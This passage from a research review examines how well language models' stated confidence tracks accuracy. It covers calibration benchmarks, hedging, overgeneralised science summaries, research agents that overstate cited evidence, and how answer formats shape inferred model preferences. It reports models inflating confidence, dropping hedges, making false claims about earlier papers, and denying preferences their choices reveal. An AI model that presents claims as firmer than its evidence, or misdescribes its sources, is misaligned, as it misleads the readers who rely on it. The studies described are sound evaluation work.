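The nine-point average covers results that varied strongly with difficulty. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%, most models were overconfident, some by more than 50 points. On easy science questions and reading comprehension, nearly all were underconfident. Psychologists have found the same *hard–easy effect* in people. A simple explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy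 ones.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the study also included LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the correct probability for each guess. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, while the correct average was 9.6%. At 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the correct average was 92.0%.

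Reasoning models did much better than chat models on this task. Their average calibration error was 0.037, against 0.150, and their stated confidence correlated more strongly with the true probability (0.94, against 0.48). They may have remembered the life tables. Another model, used as a judge, found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found them in under 1% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, and both were still better calibrated than every chat model.

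LifeEval also shows that one model can round its confidence more often than another and still be better calibrated. Like people, the models tended to round to the nearest 5%. Chat models did so in 91.4% of reports and reasoning models in 61.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90.1% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.040, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rounded 48.9% of the time and had an error of 0.098.

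### Fifteen models on private questions

ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, consists of 200 four-option questions that the researchers wrote and kept private, so that models could not have seen them in training. A quarter of the questions test spatial reasoning, a quarter test precise arithmetic, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter. The rest ask for practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

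Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. A stricter baseline is a forecaster who is as accurate as the model and states that accuracy as their confidence on every question. For accuracy a, this forecaster scores a(1 − a). The last column below lists this score for selected results.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating overall accuracy |
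|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, have the same Brier score, but more of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score comes from accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence improved on the constant forecast by 0.079, nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.040. The volunteer's confidence improved on it by 0.103, though one volunteer can't represent people in general. The stated confidence of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 was no better than the constant forecast, and Flash-Lite's was much worse.

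Claude Opus 4.6 used the full scale and was right more often when it stated higher confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a calibration error of 0.086, compared with the 0.15 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ConfidenceBench prompt defined 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess, and many of its questions were likely to elicit low confidence. Either the prompt or the questions could have affected the results, so how a model states confidence on one test may not carry over to another.

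### Overconfidence in the model's own answers

In one part of *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the researchers supplied answers, about half of them deliberately false, and told each model that the answers were its own from earlier. Only 52.1% of the answers were correct, but Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in them was 95.7%, while GPT-o3's was 53.8%.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have written it. They showed six open models a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. They measured confidence as the probability of the token "true", as a stated percentage, and as a phrase from "very low" to "very high". On MMLU, average confidence was 16, 18 and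 27 points higher, respectively, when the answer appeared as the model's own. For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points.

The researchers asked the models for their confidence in each of the four options in turn, so the confidences for one question should add up to 100%. The totals ranged from 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

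Calibration was also better when the answer seemed to come from the user, but three of every four proposed answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. On open-ended versions of the questions, confidence was still 8 to 20 points higher for answers that appeared as the model's own. A person who asks "How sure are you?" right after the model answers is therefore likely to get a higher number than one who presents the same answer as their own.

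### Prompts, parsers and missing answers

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited small open models on five tasks, with five versions of each prompt. They analyzed confidence in detail for five models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, these models answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. A second way of asking for confidence gave the same pattern.

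Some prompts rarely produced a confidence number that software could read. With one paraphrased prompt, Mistral-7B gave such a number for only 0.2% of the questions in a sentiment task and 0.6% in a news-classification task. With other prompts the share was sometimes 100%. Averaging over the prompts would hide this failure, and a calibration score would describe only the readable answers.

Measured accuracy can depend on how software extracts the answer from a model's output. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the five models to reason before answering science questions, but scored only the first character of the output, average accuracy appeared to fall from 79.6% to 14.2%. Searching the same outputs for the final answer raised it to 75.5%. Such an error would make a model's stated confidence look far too high.

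Correcting a less obvious scoring error overturned one of the results in Cacioli's paper on signal detection. The original scoring program rejected 53% of one model's answers that human checkers accepted, but 26% of another's, mainly because the models differed in wordiness. With corrected scores, the model whose confidence had seemed most informative dropped to third of four.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle refusals and hedges. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, to avoid rewarding models that refuse hard questions. But many of the refusals were about copyright, and a model that declines to quote a novel may not be uncertain about the words. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* kept only the questions that every model had answered in a readable form, which left 86 of the 230 law-school puzzles. It also dropped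 54 responses in which a model said something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because the researchers had not planned a way to score them. This removed some of the clearest expressions of doubt from the dataset.

Offering words instead of numbers does not reliably solve the problem. In Cacioli's trivia study, a scale of ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", disrupted the models' answers, and accuracy fell to 4.2% or less in five of the seven models. One model was still 65% accurate on the answers that could be read, so that particular prompt may be at fault.

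### Confidence in words

Most users judge a model's confidence from its wording, such as "this must be" or "this might be", and never ask for a number. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) measured whether that wording matches other signs of confidence. A model judge scored each step of a written chain of reasoning for *decisiveness*, from 0 to 1, using examples based on how people interpret hedging. Its scores correlated at 0.88 with human ratings on short texts.

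The researchers compared decisiveness with three estimates of the model's underlying confidence. The first used token probabilities, and the second combined these with the model's internal activity. For the third, *consistency*, they returned the model to the point just before a step, had it continue ten times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. If six of the ten agree, the confidence is 0.6. A step with a decisiveness of 0.9 then differs from that confidence by 0.3, so its faithfulness score is 0.7.

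Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, had overall scores between about 0.65 and 0.79. The researchers calculated these scores over the range of confidence that each model showed, so a model with a narrow range can score well by using the same tone throughout. Correlations are more informative. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with consistency, so a firm tone was a poor indicator of whether the model would have reasoned the same way again.

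How decisive a model sounded was also a poor guide to its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-8B had a decisiveness of 0.83 on olympiad mathematics, where it was right 63% of the time, and 0.68 on a set of very hard expert questions, where it was right 6% of the time. Its tone was less decisive on the expert questions, but not by nearly enough to match the drop in accuracy.

Training on long chains of reasoning made models sound less sure. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after such training, while its confidence as estimated from token probabilities rose from 0.74 to 0.79. The retrained model also questioned and corrected itself more often. Consistency is an imperfect standard too, since a model can repeat the same mistake ten times or reach the same conclusion by a different step. Still, phrases like "wait, let me check" may not reflect real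 doubt.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

Within a product line, newer models mostly did better on ConfidenceBench. The Brier score fell from 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6, and from 0.213 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Part of the gain came from higher accuracy. Opus 4.5 had a slightly larger calibration error than Opus 4.1, despite its lower Brier score. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score of all, although it was a recent release.

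The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort and found Brier scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. The difference between the last two is within the variation between runs, so the benefit seems to level off. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving a problem. The confidence stated afterward was often better. But on logic problems, Claude's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472 after reasoning, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

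One possible explanation is that reasoning commits a model to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gave models, including reasoning models, a chance to abstain and found that their stated confidence tracked whether they chose to answer more closely than whether the answer was right. Repeated sampling may avoid some of the problem. *The Cost of Reasoning* found that in models that handle images, reasoning usually made token probabilities less well calibrated, but agreement between repeated answers became better calibrated in all 16 comparisons.

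The hard–easy effect makes it difficult to tell whether newer models are better calibrated in general. As a model improves, a fixed set of questions becomes easier for it, so its overconfidence on that set should shrink even if it is no better at recognising its limits. Problems near those limits are a better test. On the open conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues studied, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast about six times as many successes as it achieved.

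## Comparisons with human judgements, outcome rates and hedged findings

Most questions in those tests had one right answer, so a perfectly informed model could have answered them with 100% confidence. Other questions leave room for doubt however much the model knows. A person's age and occupation don't settle whether they earn more than $50,000, and a single trial rarely settles whether a drug works. The right answer to such a question is a degree of confidence, and a model can get it wrong by being too sure or by staying too close to the middle of the scale.

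### Everyday inferences

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbCOPA, a set of 210 everyday inferences. Each pairs a situation with a possible effect, such as an accident on the highway and worse traffic than usual. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each effect on a slider from 0 to 100, with a guide that described 51–65, for example, as "somewhat likely". Eight reasoning models rated every item 30 times, using the same guide.

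People's ratings clustered at very low, 50-50 and very high likelihood, but many fell in between. The models rarely gave values in the middle, although GPT-5 was less extreme than the rest. The models' median answers were close to the human medians on items that people rated as very likely or very unlikely, but often far from them on the items in between. When a new group of people rated 30 of the items, their medians were close to the original ones across the whole scale, so the gap is not due to human ratings in the middle being too noisy to reproduce.

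Kamath and colleagues compared whole sets of answers using the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other set. When the sets are the same size, this is the average gap between their ratings, paired in order from lowest to highest. Suppose four people rate an effect at 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model answers 80 all four times. The gaps are 60, 40, 20 and 0, so the distance is 30. A model that answers 50 every time matches the people's average but still has a distance of 20, because it doesn't reproduce their spread.

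By this measure, every model was much further from the original raters than the new group of people was, partly because the models' answers varied too little. Gemini 3's answers varied less than people's on all 210 items, and the other models' answers almost never varied more than people's. Raising the temperature often made models produce endless random text before their answers varied as much as people's. Telling them to answer as a particular kind of person had little effect.

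The models' written reasoning was less one-sided than their numbers. Kamath and colleagues read 100 samples of this reasoning and found other possible outcomes discussed in 90. When the question was whether the owner of a bicycle with a flat tyre pumped it up, for example, Kimi K2's reasoning included the possibility that the owner would instead replace the tyre, take it to a shop or leave it flat. Most models also wrote longer reasoning for items on which people disagreed. Some of the uncertainty may therefore be lost when a model turns its reasoning into a number, though written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer.

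### Should one model vary like a crowd?

A model needs to reproduce the spread of human ratings if a researcher is using it to simulate survey respondents. Someone who wants advice needs one good estimate, and variation between runs only means that two users with the same question get different answers. One person asked thirty times would probably also vary less than thirty people asked once, so a model's lack of variation is weak evidence that it is a flawed adviser. The gap between the medians matters more, because it concerns the model's typical answer.

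Even that gap doesn't prove overconfidence. The human ratings in ProbCOPA are reproducible but could still be consistently wrong, and the dataset has no outcomes to check the ratings against. A model that answers 95 where people answer 80 could therefore be closer to the truth.

Pooling the answers of all the models brought them closer to the human ratings, though the fresh group of people was closer still. Pooling can help even when no single model's answers vary. If one model always answers 30 and another always answers 70, each has a distance of 25 from the four people in the example, but their pooled answers have a distance of only 10. The spread in the pooled answers comes from differences between the models, which need not match the reasons people disagree.

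A single model's lower stated confidence can also indicate that experts are likely to disagree. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) had three small models make 2,100 judgements about whether a student's explanation of a maths problem met a marking criterion, and state the probability that each judgement was correct. Three experts had judged the same cases and split two to one on 10% of them. All three models were less confident on the split cases than on the unanimous ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 83% on split cases and 91% on the others, and GPT-5.4 nano averaged 77% and 82%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three confidence values and averaged 98% and 99%, a difference too small for most users to notice.

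### Predicting individual outcomes

Census records allow a stricter test than human ratings because they contain the actual outcomes. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 17 models descriptions of people from a large American survey. In the main task, the models judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from ten facts, including age, sex, race and place of birth. People who share all ten facts can have different incomes, so even the best possible forecaster would often give a middling probability.

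The researchers first gave the models two answers, A and B, and used the probability of the token for the higher income as a risk score. *Base models*, which are trained to predict text but not instruction-tuned, gave scores close to 0.5. The instruction-tuned versions often gave scores near 0 or 1. For example, the base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 points on average, and the tuned version was overconfident by 22. Both versions had an AUROC of 0.86, so tuning did not make this model better at ranking people with higher incomes above the others.

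When Cruz and colleagues then asked for the probability as a number, the pattern reversed. The base models were more overconfident than the tuned models, which showed little bias on average. The table gives results for some of the larger models.

| | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, written number | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, written number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
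| Mixtral 8x22B (tuned) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (base) | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B (tuned) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B (base) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Yi 34B (tuned) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Asking for a number usually improved the tuned models' calibration and made their ranking slightly worse, but the calibration gain varied widely, and Yi 34B's calibration got worse. GPT-4o mini gained a lot. About 37% of the people in the test earned more than $50,000, so a forecaster who gave everyone a probability of 37% would have a Brier score of 0.233. GPT-4o mini's token probabilities scored 0.24, slightly worse than that constant forecast, although they ranked people well. Its written numbers scored 0.16. A conventional statistical model trained on 1.5 million census records scored 0.13.

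Cruz and colleagues also varied how much information Mixtral 8x7B received. Income cannot be predicted accurately from race and place of birth alone, and both the base and tuned versions gave less extreme scores with only those two facts than with more. But the tuned version did not adjust enough. Its scores were always much more spread out, with a standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.41 depending on the number of facts, while the base version's never exceeded 0.06.

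A good average can also hide differences between groups. The tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 lower than those of Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. If an employer or lender applied one threshold to everyone, that gap would disadvantage Black applicants.

These models are now old, but Müller and colleagues found in 2026 that many instruction-tuned models still have extreme token probabilities. Results are more mixed when models write their estimates as numbers. Reasoning models did well on LifeEval, the life-expectancy test, but avoided the middle of the scale in ProbCOPA. This may be because models can learn death rates from published tables, and there are no such tables for the chance that someone with a flat tyre will pump it up.

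### Summaries of limited findings

Scientific findings also come in degrees, because they apply to certain people, doses and periods, and researchers hold them with more or less confidence. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether models preserve the limits on scope when they summarize findings. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and the rest were of 100 full medical articles.

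Peters and Chin-Yee classed a conclusion as generalised if it made a claim about a whole category without a quantifier (as in "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks"), described a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then compared how often such conclusions appeared in the summaries and in the originals.

One trial found that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease. It omitted the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

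Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows the share of summaries that did, with a plain request and with a request to avoid inaccuracies.

| | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

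Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might have prompted the models to produce them, but they did not test this. They also conclude that newer models tended to overgeneralise more. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, at 41% with the plain request, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was still 40%, twice that of the abstracts, so the non-significant result is not strong evidence that it preserved their scope.

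Experts had summarised the same 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, so the researchers could also compare the models with people. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts'. If half of the experts' summaries had contained one, that ratio would mean about 83% of the models' summaries did. The experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have generalised more often.

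Peters and Chin-Yee measured the scope of claims and did not check whether the evidence supported the broader ones. They counted some broader claims that kept a hedge such as "may", and changes as slight as "was associated" to "is associated". Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. This is a fair objection to treating every change of tense as an error, but it is weaker where a summary drops a trial's doses or duration, because readers have to go back to the original to find them.

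In a follow-up experiment on such general claims, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026, *Generics in science communication*) showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people, and to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 50 trials each. On a five-point credibility scale, the models rated unquantified claims 1.05 and 0.69 points higher than laypeople did, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them about 0.2 points lower than laypeople. When asked how best to report a finding, 64% of people chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare claim 52% of the time. DeepSeek was closer to people, choosing "this study suggests" 56% of the time.

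### Lost hedges

A summary can keep the scope of a finding and still make it sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one report, lung disease was a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but a small Qwen3 model paraphrased it as the cause.

The models changed the expressed certainty of scientific findings in 37.5% to 64% of cases when they paraphrased them, and in 44% to 75% when they rewrote them as news. The rates were lower for radiology, at 24% to 38% for paraphrases and 12.5% to 27% for plain-language versions. These figures include changes in both directions, but most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse in radiology, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty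 of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version sounded more certain. People often disagree about this, and the model matched the human consensus better than the average person did, so it was a reasonable substitute for human judges. The disagreement also means that some of the changes were too subtle for many readers to notice.

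The two studies disagree about whether lowering the temperature helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0, changed certainty more often. They measured different properties, so a low temperature might narrow a claim's scope while making it sound firmer. It is therefore not a dependable way to preserve both scope and certainty.

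Research agents search for documents and combine many findings into a report with citations. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven of these agents. For each main conclusion in a report, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched for limits and contrary evidence. A model judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (severely misleading). A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially stronger or broader than the evidence.

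Across four sets of questions, 85% to 93% of the claims by Gemini Deep Research scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 23% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. Differences this large show that summarising many sources does not inevitably lead to overstatement. Even Luna, one of the best systems, had opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

Some of the excess certainty is already in the text that models read. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine learning abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. This is consistent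 with models removing hedges as they help write papers, but the timing alone can't establish it.

### Answers that crowd the middle

A model can also lose differences of degree without giving extreme answers. Suppose a teacher would give four essays 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a model rates them 6.2, 6.4, 6.6 and 6.8. The order is right, and anyone with a few of the teacher's grades could stretch the model's scores to match. But if the model has to give whole numbers, it reports 6, 6, 7 and 7. The two weakest essays now have the same grade, and no rescaling can separate them.

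A rater may also give grades near the middle because it has too little information. If a model cannot tell the four essays apart, it minimises its expected squared error by giving each the average grade, 5. These grades are right on average but don't show which essay is better. Stretching the grades can therefore correct crowding in the middle only when it comes from a compressed scale.

In the income study, the base version of Mixtral 8x22B gave scores near 0.5 but ranked people as well as the tuned version did, with an AUROC of 0.85. Gemma 2B, a much smaller base model, had an AUROC of only 0.62, so stretching its scores would have helped far less. Compressed scores also work badly with a fixed cutoff. At 0.5, the base version of Mixtral classified 68% of people correctly and the tuned version 76%, even though both ranked people equally well.

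Stated confidence can also be too low. In Burleigh's study, GPT-5.4 nano was right on 88% of the marking decisions but stated an average confidence of about 82%. A system that sent its low-confidence answers to a person or a larger model for checking could send many that were already correct.

Model judges' scores can also cluster in the middle of the scale, and it is often hard to tell whether the scale or the material causes this. For five of the seven systems in the study of research agents, the judge gave a 3 to between 41% and 63% of claims. Many of those claims may have deserved a 3, but it was also the lowest score that counted as material overstatement, so a slightly more lenient judge could have found far fewer materially overstated claims. The ranking of the systems is less sensitive to the judge's leniency than the totals are.

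In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) had several models rate the novelty of research ideas, then used a rule learned from examples to convert their average rating to the 1-to-5 scale that peer reviewers use. The converted grades were about as accurate as those reported for a method that needs access to a model's internal activity.

Zyskind's main experiment is the clearest case of a model giving a middle answer when it could give a firm one. Six leading models had to say whether earlier work had answered a research question. The 40 questions came from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models' training, and the models' searches excluded those papers, so the right answer was "no". When GPT-6 Astra had to choose between yes and no, it answered "no" 98% of the time. In ordinary answers to the same questions, it said so plainly only 8% of the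 time. It usually acknowledged that the question was open but said related work had answered most of it.

All six models showed a gap of at least 30 percentage points between the two kinds of answer. When earlier work had answered a question and the models had the paper, they said so plainly in 88% to 100% of their ordinary answers, so they did not hedge on everything. Across 22 models that read the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps.

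Some hedging is reasonable here, because an unanswered question can still be close to earlier work, but the models exaggerated how close. Of 43 claims that a cited paper nearly answered one of the new questions, 34 were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those when they checked the papers separately. Answers that sounded cautious about whether a question was new often relied on overstated claims about earlier papers.

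## Experiments that change the answer options

Some fact-checking benchmarks have no middle label. Professional fact-checkers often use one for claims that are partly right and partly wrong, such as PolitiFact's "half true" and Snopes's "mixture". Researchers who want a simple true-or-false test have to label these claims one or the other. In 2025 one team counted "half true" as true while another counted "mixture" as false, so the same kind of claim got opposite labels.

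Suppose a benchmark has 400 true claims, 400 false ones and 200 mixed ones, and allows only the answers "True" and "False". Two models label all the true and false claims correctly, but one answers "True" to every mixed claim and the other answers "False". If mixed claims count as true, the first model scores 100% and the second 80%. If they count as false, the scores are reversed. The scores don't show which model is better at recognising mixed claims, because neither model could label a claim as mixed.

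The convention also changes how well calibrated a model appears. If a model gives a mixed claim a 95% probability of being true, its Brier score on that claim is 0.0025 under the first convention and 0.9025 under the second. A probability of 50% scores 0.25 under both, but it isn't quite right either, because "half true" describes how much of a claim is accurate, not how likely the claim is to be true. A model can assign a 99% probability to a claim being half true, and expressing that requires another label rather than a finer scale between "false" and "true".

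### Values inferred from A-or-B choices

Researchers can check a model's answers on a fact-checking benchmark against evidence. When they ask what a model values, no outcome can show that the answer was wrong, so it is harder to tell how much the format affected it.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that large models have coherent preferences about the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each model most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options.

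Repeated forced choices can produce a graded result even though each answer is binary. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the *utility* of an outcome, a number for how much the model values it, varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means are 1 apart and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers worked backwards, finding the means and variances that best fitted the choices.

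Larger models' choices fitted this scheme better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Changing the wording, the punctuation or the names of the options also had little effect on the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Random answers would produce more cycles and less stable rankings.

For the most widely discussed result, Mazeika and colleagues had models compare different numbers of lives from different countries and calculated exchange rates between them. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the same model may deny any such preference when asked outright.

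An exchange rate of ten to one can come from a weak preference. The researchers modelled the utility of N lives as a × ln(N) + b, with a and b fitted to the choices. Suppose a is 0.1 for both countries and b is 0.23 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because 0.1 × ln(10) is 0.23. If the variances again add up to 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59% of the time, and ten American lives over one American life equally often. The high exchange rate here comes mostly from how little the model's choices depend on the number of lives. If a were 1, a model with the same exchange rate would choose the Japanese life 99% of the time.

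### Why pool both orders?

Some models answer "A" whichever option comes first. One explanation, from Mazeika and colleagues, is that a model with no preference between the options still has to answer, and always picking the same letter is one way to do so. A critic could instead take the pattern as proof that the model has no real preferences and is reacting to the letter.

One example is a choice between a car and a sum of money, presented in both orders. GPT-4o chose the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000 and the money in both orders when it was $10,000. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders, so the letter decided the answer only when the two options were close in value. Pooling the two orders turns "always A" into a 50-50 split, which is how the utility model represents indifference. Across many models, pooling also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.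 This is a good reason to pool, and it counters the claim that order effects alone make the preferences meaningless.

Pooling doesn't show why the answers split 50-50 at $3,000. The model might be exactly indifferent between the car and the money, in which case it should take the money if someone adds $100. It might be unable to compare the two, in which case it might keep answering "A" over a range of thousands of dollars. Or it might slightly prefer one, but have a habit of picking "A" that outweighs the preference.

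Weak preferences can also look strong. If a model only slightly prefers one outcome but picks it in every run, whichever outcome is listed first, the preference is recorded as 100%, the same as an overwhelming one. Researchers can then judge its strength only indirectly, from how often the model picks each of the two outcomes over other outcomes.

### Adding a neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether GPT-4o would rank countries if it could decline to. They asked the model to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another, using the 11 countries from Mazeika and colleagues' analysis. One version of the question had a four-point scale, on which the model could strongly or somewhat prefer either option. The other added a midpoint, "No preference".

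On the four-point scale, which let GPT-4o say it "somewhat" preferred a country but not that it had no preference, the model favoured some countries over others. On the five-point scale, which included "No preference", it chose that option in every comparison, so all 11 countries had the same average score of 0.50.

Khan and colleagues conclude that model outputs of this kind largely reflect how the question is put rather than stable preferences. Their result seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4o openly ranks people by nationality. It is less decisive against the exchange rates, because they averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, as they acknowledge, and always compared one life with one life. A model that values all lives equally should be neutral when the numbers are equal, but should prefer to save ten Americans over one Japanese person. A model that has only learned to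 avoid ranking nationalities might choose "No preference" in both cases. Offering the neutral option with unequal numbers would help to distinguish the two.

Something about the countries seems to have influenced the forced ranking. Khan and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first option would have cancelled out. This influence may have only broken ties, but that would still matter if software makes a model choose between two equally qualified job applicants.

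The same study also tested the effect of format in a hiring task with less sensitive options. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and five models judged them. Their ratings were generally more spread out when they compared two letters directly than when they rated each letter separately. Differences between the separate ratings tended to cluster near zero. Direct comparison can therefore produce a more decisive answer than separate ratings, even when both formats include a neutral option.

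Changing the number of points had a smaller effect in that task. Khan and colleagues compared four-, five- and six-point scales after rescaling the ratings to a 0–1 range. The standard deviation of the average ratings across the three scales was 0.03 to 0.09, depending on the cultural contrast. As with numerical confidence scales, adding or removing a few points usually matters less than whether the scale includes the answer the model would otherwise give.

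### "Equal" and "depends"

The country test used one model and one kind of question. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. It studied the gap between *stated preferences*, the values a model endorses in the abstract, and *revealed preferences*, the values its choices favour in a concrete case.

To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked which of two values should take priority when they conflict. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each of two actions served different values. In one dilemma, an AI system monitors a clinical trial. They ranked the 16 values by how often each won, once for the stated answers and once for the dilemmas, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the lists match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

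In the forced version, a model had to choose one of the two values or actions. In the expanded version, it could also answer that they were equal or that it depended. With those options, the share of stated answers that were neutral ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models.

Much of this neutrality is reasonable. Whether privacy should outweigh truthfulness depends on whose privacy is at stake and what the truth would be used for. But some of the questions were about which value should "usually" have priority, and "it depends on the situation" doesn't fully answer that. A doctor, for example, can think that honesty usually outweighs comfort and still know of exceptions.

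Mahajan and colleagues left the neutral answers out of the rankings, and the results depended heavily on which side of the comparison allowed them:

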